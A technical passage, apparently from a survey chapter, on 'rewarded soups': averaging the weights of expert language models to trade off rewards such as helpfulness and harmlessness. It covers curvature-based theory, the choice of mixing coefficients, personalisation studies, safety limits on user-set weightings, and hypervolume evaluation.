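A second line of reasoning ignores the outputs and treats each reward as a function of the weights. Close to its highest point, a smooth function looks like a quadratic hill. Rame and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which each hill is equally steep in all directions and each expert has reached the top of its own:

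$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2.$$

The positive number $\eta_i$ says how fast reward $i$ falls as the weights move away from expert $i$. To find the best model for a requested weighting $\mu$, set the gradient of $\sum_i\mu_iR_i(\theta)$ to zero:

$$-2\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i(\theta-\theta_i)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i\theta_i}{\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i}.$$

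The solution is a weighted average of the experts, with non-negative coefficients that sum to 1, so it is a soup. In this setting, every weighting of the rewards has an optimal soup, and the soups reach the whole Pareto front. Linear mode connectivity also holds, because each reward is concave and so never falls below the straight line between two of its points. Each reward can include the same KL penalty without changing the argument, since the reward weights sum to 1 and the weighted sum therefore contains the penalty once.

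The best coefficients $\lambda_i$ are proportional to $\mu_i\eta_i$, the importance of each reward times its steepness. If two rewards are equally important but the first is three times as steep, the best soup puts three quarters of the weight on the first expert. Setting $\lambda=\mu$ is therefore exactly optimal only when the rewards are equally steep.

### The cost of one coefficient for every parameter

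In a real network, some weights matter a lot for one reward and little for another. Rame and colleagues allow for this by giving each reward a separate curvature $\eta_i^j$ for each parameter $j$:

$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\sum_j\eta_i^j\big(\theta^j-\theta_i^j\big)^2.$$

This is the case of *diagonal* curvature, in which every parameter affects the reward independently of the others. For two rewards, let $\mu$ be the requested weight of the second and $1-\mu$ that of the first. The best value of each parameter still lies between the experts' values, but the second expert's ideal share now differs from parameter to parameter:

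$$\hat\lambda^j=\frac{\mu\,\eta_2^j}{(1-\mu)\,\eta_1^j+\mu\,\eta_2^j}.$$

A soup has a single $\lambda$ for all of them, and this is the only source of loss in the model.

Take two parameters, with the first expert at $(0,0)$ and the second at $(1,1)$. Let the first reward have curvatures $(2/3,\,1/3)$ and the second $(1/3,\,2/3)$, and let both rewards have a maximum of 1. Each expert then scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. For an equal weighting, the best soup is the midpoint $(1/2,\,1/2)$. Its score on the first reward is

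$$1-\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14=0.75,$$

and by symmetry it scores 0.75 on the second. The ideal shares are $1/3$ for the first parameter and $2/3$ for the second, so the true optimum is $(1/3,\,2/3)$. Each parameter there is closer to the expert whose reward is more sensitive to it. The optimum scores

$$1-\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac19-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac49=\tfrac79\approx0.778$$

on each reward, which is $1/36$, or about 0.028, more than the soup.

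The gap grows as the rewards' sensitivities become less alike. The table shows the same calculation for other curvatures that sum to 1. The ratio is that of the larger curvature to the smaller.

| Curvature ratio | Curvatures for reward 1 | Curvatures for reward 2 | Best soup | True optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.028 |
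| 10 | 10/11, 1/11 | 1/11, 10/11 | 0.750 | 0.917 | 0.167 |
| No limit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.250 |

In the last row, each reward depends on only one parameter, so the rewards don't conflict. The ideal model takes the first parameter from the first expert and the second from the second expert, and scores 1 on both rewards. The soup still moves each parameter halfway, so it scores 0.75. The soup comfortably satisfies linear mode connectivity in every row, since the average of the experts' scores is 0.5.

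Rame and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. It depends on the largest curvature ratio over all the parameters,

$$M=\max_j\frac{\max(\eta_1^j,\eta_2^j)}{\min(\eta_1^j,\eta_2^j)},$$

and on how much each expert's own reward falls when the other expert takes its place. When both falls have the same size $\Delta$, the best soup's weighted reward is below the optimum by at most

$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2(M-1)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2+M}\;\Delta.$$

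The proof treats the ideal shares $\hat\lambda^j$ as a random variable. The loss is proportional to their variance, and a standard inequality limits the variance of any variable confined to a known range. With an equal weighting and $\Delta=1$, the formula gives exactly $1/36$ for $M=2$ and 0.167 for $M=10$, so the loss in the example is the largest the theorem allows. The limit is lower for uneven weightings, falling to 0.038 for $M=10$ when one reward has 90% of the weight.

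In this model, halving the distance between the experts divides both the loss and $\Delta$ by four. The loss as a fraction of $\Delta$ therefore depends only on $M$ and $\mu$, so having experts close together isn't enough. Nearby experts make the quadratic approximation more accurate, but they also leave less of a trade-off to adjust.

$M$ is the maximum over every parameter in the network, so one unusual weight can make it very large. Rame and colleagues plot ratios of 2 and 10 as illustrations and did not measure them. They suggest choosing a coefficient for each parameter from an estimate of its curvature, but this is difficult for networks with billions of parameters. Scaling each layer separately is a coarser fix.

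### When parameters interact

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, drop the restriction to diagonal curvature. They work with losses, which training minimises, but the algebra is the same. If a matrix $H_i$ describes how objective $i$ curves in every direction, including interactions between parameters, the best model for the weighted objective is

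$$\hat\theta=\big((1-\mu)H_1+\mu H_2\big)^{-1}\big((1-\mu)H_1\theta_1+\mu H_2\theta_2\big).$$

When $H_1=H_2$, the matrices cancel and the solution is the ordinary average with $\lambda=\mu$. When they differ, training on both objectives together can keep the first expert's values in directions where the second objective is flat, whereas averaging moves the weights the same fraction of the way toward the second expert's in every direction.

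They compared merging with joint training on judges, models that decide whether a response meets a criterion such as factual correctness. For each of six criteria, they trained one LoRA adapter on single responses, one on pairs of responses and one on both. They tested all the models on single responses. The jointly trained adapters had an average F1, a measure of accuracy, of 90.4 across the criteria. The merges averaged 86.6 even with the best coefficient for each criterion, below the 87.9 of the adapters trained only on single responses.

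The result fits the theory, but it's weak evidence about rewarded soups because training was supervised, the test measured only one of the two tasks, and the researchers designed the pairs to favour joint training. They treat the gap as evidence that the curvatures differ, but scores alone can't rule out other causes.

Their analysis also identifies an advantage of averaging that the quadratic results leave out. Real experts miss their optima by a random amount, and averaging cancels part of this error. If two experts' errors have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error of their equal average has variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$, which is half the original when the errors are uncorrelated. Rame and colleagues suggest that this kind of effect explains why soups sometimes outperform scalarised MORL. Under the quadratic theory alone, a soup could at best match a perfectly trained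 MORL policy.

### A bound for rewards that are not quadratic

Nie and colleagues extend the guarantee to a wider class of rewards. Their 2025 theorem needs each reward to be *smooth*, meaning that its slope changes by at most $L_i$ per unit of distance. Each reward must also be *strongly concave*, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction by at least $m_i>0$. Let $R_\mu=(1-\mu)R_1+\mu R_2$. For experts that have each reached the maximum of a single reward, the theorem becomes

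$$\max_\theta R_\mu(\theta)-\max_\lambda R_\mu(\theta_\lambda)\;\le\;\frac{\max\!\big((1-\mu)^2L_1^2,\;\mu^2L_2^2\big)}{2\big((1-\mu)m_1+\mu m_2\big)}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2.$$

The proof has two main steps. First, strong concavity guarantees that where a reward's gradient is small, the reward is close to its maximum. Second, smoothness limits the gradient at the soup, because each reward's gradient is zero at its own expert and can grow only at a bounded rate with distance from it.

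The theorem also covers experts trained on mixtures of the rewards, like those of Nie and colleagues, which weighted the two goals 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. In the simplest quadratic case, with equal curvature everywhere, soups of such experts are exactly optimal for requested reward weights between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, the loss grows with the square of the distance to the nearer end of the range.

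The theorem applies more widely, but its bound is much less precise. In the two-parameter example with a curvature ratio of 2, the upper bound on the loss is 0.67, while the true loss is 0.028. With a ratio of 10, the bound is 4.5, more than the whole difference between a perfect score and zero. Even when the curvatures are identical and the soup is exactly optimal, the bound is 0.25. The theorem is best read as showing that, for a given shape of the rewards, the worst possible loss falls with the square of the distance between the experts.

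### Where the assumptions fail

All these guarantees for rewards assume that each reward is a concave function of the weights and that each expert maximizes its own reward. Real networks do not satisfy this globally. Nie and colleagues say that the reward landscape in deep learning is highly non-concave, and they defend the assumption only near a solution found by fine-tuning. Elsewhere it can fail, as it did for the simulated cheetah. Between two points, a concave reward never falls below the lower of them, but the cheetah's equal soup earned far less than the soups on either side of it.

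Strong concavity is doubtful even close to a solution. It requires every change to the weights to lower the reward, but many changes to a network's weights have no effect. For example, doubling a LoRA adapter's $B$ and halving its $A$ leaves the model unchanged. The weighted reward has zero curvature along such a direction, which makes the bound infinite. Nie and colleagues note that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, adds some curvature, but this is curvature in the penalised objective, not in the reward a user cares about.

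The experts may also not have fully maximized their own objectives. When Nie and colleagues moved the weights beyond the line between their two experts, they found models with higher rewards and lower penalties than the soups. This could not happen if each expert had maximized its objective and both objectives were quadratic, with the same curvature as each other and in every direction. The line between the experts would then contain the best model for every weighting of the objectives in the range the experts cover.

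Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, for the KL penalty and most related penalties, the best policy for a weighted reward is not guaranteed to be among the averages of the experts' weights. Their example uses attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Attention depends on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so reversing the signs of both leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the original with the reversed version sets both matrices to zero, as in the example with LoRA factors. *Bone Soups* (2025) also constructs a case with two rewards in which merging single-reward experts misses the optimum.

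Knowing how well each expert behaves is therefore never enough to guarantee a good average. A guarantee also has to account for where the experts' weights lie, which is why it matters that they start from the same model. Fine-tuning that makes small changes to a trained model is unlikely to reverse a whole matrix in one expert and not in another. None of the theorems gives a limit on how far training can go before the experts leave the region where the approximations hold, so a developer has to find out by measuring the soups' rewards.

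## Setting the proportions for a use or a user

After training the experts, a developer has to choose the mixing coefficients λ. The quick way is to set λ equal to the requested weighting μ, which for the pharmacist would give the helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity experts shares of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The slower way is to build soups with many values of λ, run each on validation prompts (prompts kept out of training), and keep the soup that scores best under μ.

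Rame and colleagues tested both methods on image captioning, with one expert for BLEU1 and one for ROUGE. They varied the weighting of the two scores and compared each method with the best soup for that weighting. Copying μ and choosing λ on a separate set of images both came close to the best. The test covered only one pair of rewards on one task, and there are good reasons to expect copying to do worse elsewhere.

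### Why copying is only a first guess

In the simplest quadratic model, the best shares depend on each reward's curvature as well as its importance. If two rewards matter equally but the first has a curvature of 1 and the second a curvature of 4, the best shares are λ = (0.2, 0.8). The table shows how far each reward falls below its maximum when the experts' weights are one unit apart.

| λ | Fall in reward 1 | Fall in reward 2 | Weighted fall |
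|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), copied from μ | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| (0.2, 0.8), the best | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.400 |
| (0, 1), second expert alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |

The copied mix does worse here than the second expert alone, because performance drops considerably as the weights move away from that expert, and an equal mix moves them halfway to the first.

Steepness also depends on units. If the developer scores the second reward out of 100 instead of out of 1, its curvature rises a hundredfold and it dominates the weighted sum, but a copied λ stays the same. A weighting is therefore hard to interpret until the rewards share a scale. Shen and colleagues subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both measured on separate data. This removes arbitrary units, though two standardised rewards can still differ in steepness.

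With language models, the loss from copying can be substantial. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, compared copied coefficients with ideal ones and found that copying lost up to 24.7% of the attainable weighted reward, with the largest loss on a summarisation task with three rewards. The ideal coefficients in this comparison seem to vary from prompt to prompt, but an ordinary soup uses the same coefficients for every prompt, so even the best fixed λ would probably recover only part of the loss.

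Kong and colleagues vary λ because prompts differ in what is at stake. If someone asks how long to boil an egg, almost any answer is harmless, so the helpfulness expert could make up nearly all of the mix. Its share should be smaller for a question about mixing cleaning products, where a bad answer could cause harm. In their method, a small network uses the model's internal state at each layer to set the experts' shares for that layer. All the experts have to stay loaded, so the result is no longer a single averaged model. They also tested a simpler version that picks one set of shares per prompt and uses it in every layer. It did much worse than the full method, so adapting λ to the prompt may not help much by itself.

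### Searching a grid

With steps of $1/m$ and $N$ rewards, the number of possible settings is

$$\binom{m+N-1}{N-1}.$$

Varying the proportions in steps of 0.1 gives 11 settings for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. To try each setting, the developer only has to average existing weights and test the resulting model, and testing takes most of the compute. With 200 validation prompts, that means generating and scoring 2,200 responses for two rewards, 13,200 for three and 200,200 for five.

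A full grid is impractical for large libraries of experts. With 16 rewards, the size of the smallest library Shen and colleagues built, it would have about 3.3 million settings. Rame and colleagues' general recipe instead draws a fixed number of settings at random and keeps the best. One could also start from the copied weighting and test only nearby settings.

The developer needs to do this work only once for a given set of rewards and prompts, because each tested soup's average score on each reward doesn't depend on the customer. For a new customer with a new μ, the developer can compute the weighted sum of those scores for every tested soup and pick the soup with the highest sum. Kong and colleagues serve users this way from a stored set of up to 20 solutions for two rewards and 40 for three.

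Which proportions score best in a large search also depends partly on luck, especially when there are few validation prompts. Their score on those prompts will tend to be too high, so they need a second test on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

### Wishes that are not a weighted sum

Some customers can't express what they want as a weighting. The school might say that harmlessness must reach 0.6 and that, above this level, only helpfulness counts. Take three soups with invented scores:

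| Soup | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The school should get B. B has the highest weighted sum only if the weight on helpfulness is between 0.5 and 0.6. Below that range C has the highest, and above it A does. Nobody could know the range before seeing the scores, so it would be a mistake to ask the school for a μ. Once the developer has the scores, they can apply the school's rule directly.

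Sometimes no weighting selects the desired soup. If B scored 0.65 and 0.55 instead, it would still be the only soup with both scores above a half, but it would lie below the straight line between A and C, so under any weighted sum at least one of them would beat it. If A and C are the two experts, a B like this also violates linear mode connectivity, so the problem is most likely where interpolating between the experts gives poor results.

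Kong and colleagues use a measure that can select such a point, the *Tchebyshev utility*:

$$u_\mu=\max_i\;\mu_i\,\lvert r_i-r_i^{*}\rvert.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score on reward $i$ and $r_i^{*}$ is the highest attainable score on it. The measure is the largest weighted shortfall, so lower is better. If the highest attainable score on each reward is 0.9 and the weights are equal, A gets 0.30, C gets 0.25 and the weaker version of B gets 0.175, so B is best.

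Soups have less theoretical support for wishes of this kind. Rame and colleagues' guarantees cover only weighted sums of the training rewards, and they acknowledge that human preferences don't always take this form. As a partial check, they scored soups of the BLEU1 and ROUGE experts on other caption measures, which are not weighted sums of those two. Mixing improved on the experts there too, though the best mix depended on the measure. For BLEU2, which compares pairs of words, it was mostly the BLEU1 expert. But all these measures compare a caption with human-written ones, so they are more alike than a minimum standard of safety and average helpfulness are. Rame and colleagues suggest adding experts for new rewards over time, so that the mixtures cover more of what people want.

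### Personalised soups

Jang and colleagues built their 2023 experiment around individual users. They started from Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, and defined six preferences in three opposed pairs:

| Dimension | One preference | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the answer | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
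| Length | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly and funny, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

Each simulated user takes one side of every pair, which makes eight kinds of user.

To train the reward models, Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from a public instruction dataset. A larger model, Tulu-30B, wrote two answers to each prompt while following a given preference, and GPT-4 chose the one that fitted the preference better. Reward models trained only on pairs of good answers had made PPO less reliable, so the researchers added a neutral answer and a negative one. Each prompt then gave four comparisons, with both large and subtle differences between answers: the better good answer against the other good one, a good answer against the neutral one, a good answer against the negative one, and the neutral answer against the negative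 one.

They then trained one policy per preference with PPO and LoRA, in one pass over the prompts. For each user, they averaged the weights of the three policies that matched the user's choices.

The main rival was a preference-conditioned policy, which they called *Prompted-MORL*. During its training, each prompt ended with a written description of three preferences, such as elementary, concise and friendly. One reward model scored the answer separately for each preference, and PPO maximised the average of the three scores. The policy saw all eight combinations in training. The other rivals were:

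- Tulu-7B without changes
- Tulu-7B with the preferences written in the prompt
- ordinary RLHF, trained on GPT-4's view of which answer was better in general
- a model that imitated the answers GPT-4 had chosen for each preference.

Jang and colleagues tested the methods on 50 open-ended prompts, after removing any wording that asked for a certain style or level. A judge compared two methods' answers on each of the user's three preferences. A method gained a point for each preference it won and lost a point for each it lost, and a positive total won the comparison. An answer that was better on expertise, worse on style and equal on length therefore tied. GPT-4 judged 400 comparisons between each pair of methods, and 24 crowdworkers judged 240. The win rate excludes ties, and the table gives each method's average win rate against the other five.

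| Method | GPT-4 as judge (%) | People as judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised soups | 55.23 | 55.29 |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Imitation of chosen answers | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Preferences in the prompt only | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57 | 46.71 |
| Unchanged Tulu-7B | 44.04 | 42.36 |

GPT-4 ranked the soups first, while people ranked Prompted-MORL first. When the two were compared directly, the soups won 53.04% of GPT-4's verdicts, excluding ties, and Prompted-MORL won 56.21% of people's. Either lead could be due to chance. Prompted-MORL's result with people comes from 86 wins, 67 losses and 87 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur about one time in seven, even if every comparison were independent. A lead at least as large as the one GPT-4 gave the soups would occur about three times in ten.

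For several pairs of methods, the human preference percentages in the main results also don't match the counts in an appendix. Prompted-MORL beats the imitation model 56.52% to 43.48% in the main results, but the counts are 94 wins to 93. Recalculating the human averages from the counts puts imitation first with 57.5%, then Prompted-MORL with 57.2% and the soups with 54.2%. People did not prefer the soups overall by either calculation, but they did prefer them to the unchanged model and to ordinary RLHF. The experiment supports the claim that separately trained policies can be useful in combination, but it does not settle which training method is best.

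#### Adding preferences later

Jang and colleagues then added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They trained two new policies for the soups and kept the other six, but had to retrain Prompted-MORL on all 16 combinations. They argue that the amount of training grows linearly with the number of preferences for the soups and exponentially for Prompted-MORL. GPT-4 gave the soups 59.06% of the decided contests, a larger lead than with eight combinations, possibly because Prompted-MORL's single policy had to learn twice as many combinations at once. The larger lead is only suggestive, because no people judged this test and human judges had previously disagreed with GPT-4 about the same two methods.

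The sample answers from this test are uneven. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the soup for an elementary, concise and friendly answer produced "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!" Other samples contain invented words and confused botany. Averaging may not be the cause, since the paper shows no answers from competing models to the same question, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 made many mistakes even without averaging.

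#### The effect on general helpfulness

When the researchers asked GPT-4 only which answer was better in general, ordinary RLHF did best, which is unsurprising because it was the only method trained on that question. The soups, Prompted-MORL and the imitation model were about as helpful as the unchanged Tulu-7B, so personalisation lost the gain from RLHF. Writing the preferences into the prompt without training made the model clearly less helpful.

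#### What the experiment leaves open

Jang and colleagues tested on only fifty prompts, and they used the same prompts to choose the checkpoint of each policy with the highest average reward. The scores may therefore be too high for every method trained with PPO. GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and acted as a judge, which favours methods that learned from those labels. This can't explain why it ranked the soups above Prompted-MORL, because both learned from them.

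A more basic limit is that each user chose one side of each pair of preferences, so no user wanted an answer that was only partly concise or friendly. This also meant that the researchers never merged two opposed policies. The experiment tests whether a model can be elementary, concise and friendly at the same time, but not whether mixing the concise and very informative policies gives an answer of medium length, which is the kind of trade-off that λ is supposed to control.

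### Learning the mixture from a user's choices

Few people could say whether they weight brevity at 0.2 or 0.3, but most can choose which of two answers they prefer. Two methods from 2026 estimate the mixture from such choices.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, update the mixture online, which means after each choice. First they train a library of policies, each on comparisons that reflect one preference. For any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, policy $k$ then provides a score:

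$$s_k(y)=\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The score is high if training on preference $k$ made the answer more likely. For a policy that is optimal under a KL penalty, the score equals the reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when the user compares two answers, so the policies can replace reward models.

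Let $\Delta$ be the list of score differences between the answer the user chose and the one the user rejected. The method predicts the choice with probability $p=\sigma(\lambda^\top\Delta)$, which makes fitting λ an ordinary logistic regression. After each choice, it updates λ and a matrix $S$ that represents how uncertain λ still is:

$$S_{\text{new}}^{-1}=S^{-1}+p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top,\qquad \lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+(1-p)\,S_{\text{new}}\Delta.$$

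If the current mixture already predicted the choice with confidence, $1-p$ is small and λ hardly moves. A surprising choice moves it further.

Suppose there are two policies, λ is (0.5, 0.5) and $S$ is the identity matrix. The user picks an answer that the first policy scores 2 points higher than the other answer and the second policy scores 1 point lower. Before the update, the predicted probability of this choice was $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$. The update raises the first coefficient to 0.85 and lowers the second to 0.33.

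These coefficients add up to 1.18, which the method allows. They can also be negative, if a user keeps rejecting what some policy favours. In a further departure from rewarded soups, the main version of the method combines the policies' logits instead of their weights:

$$\text{logit}_{\text{user}}=\Big(1-\sum_k\lambda_k\Big)\text{logit}_{\text{start}}+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\text{logit}_k.$$

It is therefore an ensemble and not a single merged model. Chow and colleagues also describe applying the coefficients to LoRA adapters.

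They tested the method with Gemma 3 models of up to 4 billion parameters on three tasks, each with five simulated users whose preferences were not used to train the library. The first task used general questions, with 30 policies built around helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and public reward models simulated the users. In the second, 32 policies wrote prompts for an image generator over five rounds. The third was sleep coaching, with 15 policies for high, medium and low levels of five personality traits, and another language model rated the conversations. Averaged over users, the method reached 83%, 88% and 72% of the performance of a model trained by RLHF for each user.

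It also beat personalised soups, even after Chow and colleagues tuned the soups' weights. They attribute this to the space in which their method combines policies. But the two methods differ in what they combine and which coefficients they allow, so the result doesn't show that averaging weights was the soups' weakness. When the researchers randomly removed policies from the library, performance dropped sharply once fewer than 7 remained for the general questions, 5 for the images and 13 for sleep coaching. A library can match a user's taste only if some combination of its policies expresses it.

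Shen and colleagues merge model weights using a fixed set of the user's choices between pairs of answers. For each pair, they compute the differences in the standardised rewards and divide them by the largest, which gives a list $d$ of values between −1 and 1. They assume that the user prefers the first answer with probability $\sigma(w^\top d/\tau)$, where $w$ is the user's unknown μ and the temperature $\tau$ describes how consistently the user follows it. The method starts from a prior centred on equal weights, updates it with the choices, and takes the average of the updated distribution as λ. If there are no choices, it merges the models equally.

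The table shows how often simulated users preferred this merge after 100 choices, leaving out ties. Each row is a separate contest.

| Rival | Radiology summaries (%) | Image captions (%) | Stories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Merge with weights that a language model guessed from a description of the user | 59.6 | 72.0 | 58.9 |
| Merge with the single best-fitting weights and no prior | 28.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
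| Adapted version of spectral souping | 24.3 | 15.6 | 33.2 |
| Separate DPO training for each user | 37.9 | 7.9 | 36.1 |

Ten choices were enough to improve on the equal merge in all three tasks. A hundred choices also gave better proportions than a language model guessed from a written description. So asking users to compare answers is worthwhile.

The results in the lower rows are less favorable. Averaging over all plausible weightings keeps λ near equal shares when there is little evidence. The resulting coefficients varied less between samples of 100 choices than the best-fitting ones did, but users preferred the outputs from the best-fitting ones. The adapted version of spectral souping did better than both. It allows negative coefficients and adds up the experts' full updates, while Shen and colleagues average the LoRA factors separately, so some of its lead may come from a more exact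 merge. Training a model for each user with DPO also won every comparison at 100 choices, most clearly on captions, but at 500 choices it lost on radiology summaries and was about level on stories.

More choices don't help if none of the pairs differ in harmlessness, because the user's choices then contain no direct evidence about how much harmlessness matters, and the estimate depends on the prior. A developer should therefore show pairs that differ on every reward. Even a perfect estimate of μ may not give the best merge, because the method uses the estimated weights directly as λ. Shen and colleagues explicitly assume that the best merge has those coefficients.

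Nearly all the users in both studies were language models or reward models. The exception was one of the researchers on Shen's team, who made choices as a picture-book reader and as a magazine editor, and in each role preferred the model fitted to it. Real users may be less consistent, and may lose patience well before they have made a hundred comparisons.

### Limits on what users can set

If harmlessness is one of the rewards, a user who controls the weighting can give it less weight. Kong and colleagues show the possible effect by asking their system, under three weightings, how to hack an entire computer network.

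| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Began to explain how an attack works | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Refused and pointed to legitimate security resources | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1 | Refused in one sentence | 0.30 | 0.79 |

The change needs no training, so anyone with access to the experts could make it with little compute. Kong and colleagues therefore present their system as a tool for research rather than for deployment as it stands. A rewarded soup offers the same control. With methods that learn from choices, a user who repeatedly picks the riskier answer also lowers the weight on harmlessness, without changing a setting. If such a method allows negative coefficients, it could even subtract the harmlessness expert. Rame and colleagues found in captioning experiments that negative coefficients can be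 used to reduce a reward deliberately.

Rame and colleagues also see risks when users have no bad intentions, because a model that adapts to each person may reinforce that person's biases, narrow the information they see and make public debate more polarised. They endorse "personalization within bounds", a phrase from Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, and suggest that expert models trained on diverse and carefully inspected rewards could set the bounds.

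Linear mode connectivity gives this suggestion some support. Where it holds for harmlessness, no soup with non-negative coefficients scores lower on harmlessness than its least harmless expert. If a developer makes every expert meet a minimum standard of harmlessness, these soups will also meet it on average. For example, the helpfulness expert's reward could include a penalty for dangerous answers. Users could still choose between cautious and direct answers, but no setting would remove all caution.

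Another approach is to restrict the settings. The developer could require the harmlessness expert to have a share of at least 0.3, but the same share could be enough in one soup and too little in another. It is safer to test the soups on dangerous prompts and offer only those that pass. An average score over everyday prompts is not enough, because a model can score well on thousands of harmless questions and still explain how to attack a network. Kong and colleagues advise testing again before using a chosen setting in a new domain, since safe behaviour on familiar prompts may not carry over.

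Such a limit need not sacrifice much. In the hacking example, moving from full weight on safety to an equal weighting lowered the safety score by only 0.05 and raised helpfulness by 0.35. The large loss of safety came between the equal weighting and full weight on helpfulness, a range the limit could exclude. One prompt isn't enough to tell how general this is, but the developer can easily check it on a grid of soups they have already scored.

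The school can choose a cautious soup for its pupils and prevent them from changing it, while the pharmacist can adjust the balance within the range the developer allows. These restrictions work only while the developer runs the model. Once the experts' weights are public, anyone can average them in any proportion or use the helpfulness expert alone.

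## Measuring the range of trade-offs a soup covers

A developer who has scored a grid of soups can use the same scores to check whether the soups are good compromises and whether customers gain anything by choosing among them. With two rewards, the evaluation goes as follows:

1. Score the starting model and both experts on both rewards, using test prompts kept out of training.
2. Average the experts with λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and score each soup on the same prompts.
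3. Plot every model as a point, with one reward on each axis.
4. Check that each soup scores at least as high on both rewards as the average of the experts' scores in the same proportions.
5. Remove every soup that another soup dominates. The remaining points are the soups' front.
6. Train separate policies on weighted sums of the rewards, change nothing else about the training, and add them to the plot.

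Rame and colleagues worked in much the same order in 2023. They also plotted checkpoints from each expert's training run, which show whether the expert was still improving when training stopped.

Suppose the helpfulness expert scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the harmlessness expert scores 0.2 and 0.9 (these numbers are invented). An equal soup scores 0.6 and 0.7. It passes step 4 because both scores are above the experts' averages of 0.55 and 0.60. A soup that scored 0.55 and 0.65 would drop out at step 5 because the equal soup is better on both rewards.

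Step 4 needs the values of λ as well as the plot. A soup that scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.55 on harmlessness lies well above the straight line between the two experts, where a helpfulness of 0.8 corresponds to a harmlessness of only 0.39. If the helpfulness expert's share is 0.7, the soup satisfies the inequality for linear mode connectivity, which requires scores of at least 0.69 and 0.48. If the share is 0.5, the requirement is 0.55 and 0.60, and the soup fails on harmlessness, even though its point on the plot is the same. Rame and colleagues took fronts above the straight line as confirmation of the inequality, but this is a slightly weaker test. For captions they also plotted each reward against λ, and found that BLEU1 changed in a straight line and ROUGE along a quadratic curve. The weaker property is enough for a customer who picks a soup by its measured scores, but the inequality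 matters to someone who wants to predict what a given λ will do.

Each point is also an estimate, so a soup with lucky scores is more likely to survive step 5. As with the search for λ, a separate test is needed before anyone chooses a soup, as Hayes and colleagues also recommend. Giving all models the same random inputs can reduce the noise in the scores. In their image tests, Rame and colleagues generated 1,000 images per model and started every model from the same noise for a given prompt.

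### What "Pareto-optimal" can mean here

The true Pareto front is unknown, so Rame and colleagues consider only the weights that one fine-tuning procedure can reach. Nobody can search all of those weights, so the researchers use scalarised MORL, which applies the same procedure to weighted sums of the rewards, as a stand-in for the front. Their evidence that soups are Pareto-optimal is that the policies trained with MORL do no better.

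The MORL policies are an imperfect stand-in for the true front. In some tests the soups scored higher than these policies, which couldn't happen if the policies were on the front. For several tasks, the researchers trained only one MORL policy, weighting the rewards equally, to save computation. This is the most useful single comparison, because a MORL policy with all the weight on one reward is the same as the expert for that reward, but it leaves the rest of the range untested.

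One result is also direct evidence that the soups are not strictly optimal. When Rame and colleagues mixed the experts with a policy trained on the equally weighted sum of BLEU1 and ROUGE in the captioning test for those two scores, the same procedure produced better trade-offs than those on the soups' front. They acknowledge this as a limit on their second hypothesis, and point out that they wrote only "towards" Pareto-optimal alignment in their title.

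### Hypervolume

Two fronts often cross, so neither is better everywhere. Researchers usually reduce each front to a single number, the *hypervolume*. With two rewards, this is the area, measured from a fixed *reference point*, of the score pairs that at least one point on the front matches or beats on both rewards. With more rewards, it is a volume.

Take the two experts and the equal soup from the example, at (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.3), and use the origin as the reference point. The area splits into three vertical strips:

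$$0.2\times0.9+(0.6-0.2)\times0.7+(0.9-0.6)\times0.3=0.18+0.28+0.09=0.55.$$

Adding the soup at (0.8, 0.55) replaces the last strip with two, with areas of 0.11 and 0.03, and raises the total to 0.60. A dominated soup adds nothing, since other points already cover its area.

#### The reference point and the scale

The origin was an arbitrary choice of reference point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule of putting the reference point slightly below the worst score on each objective among the non-dominated points. Its version uses a margin of a tenth of the range of the scores. For the first three points, this gives a reference point of (0.13, 0.24) and a hypervolume of 0.248. The fourth point still adds 0.05, but that is now a gain of 20%, compared with 9% when measured from the origin.

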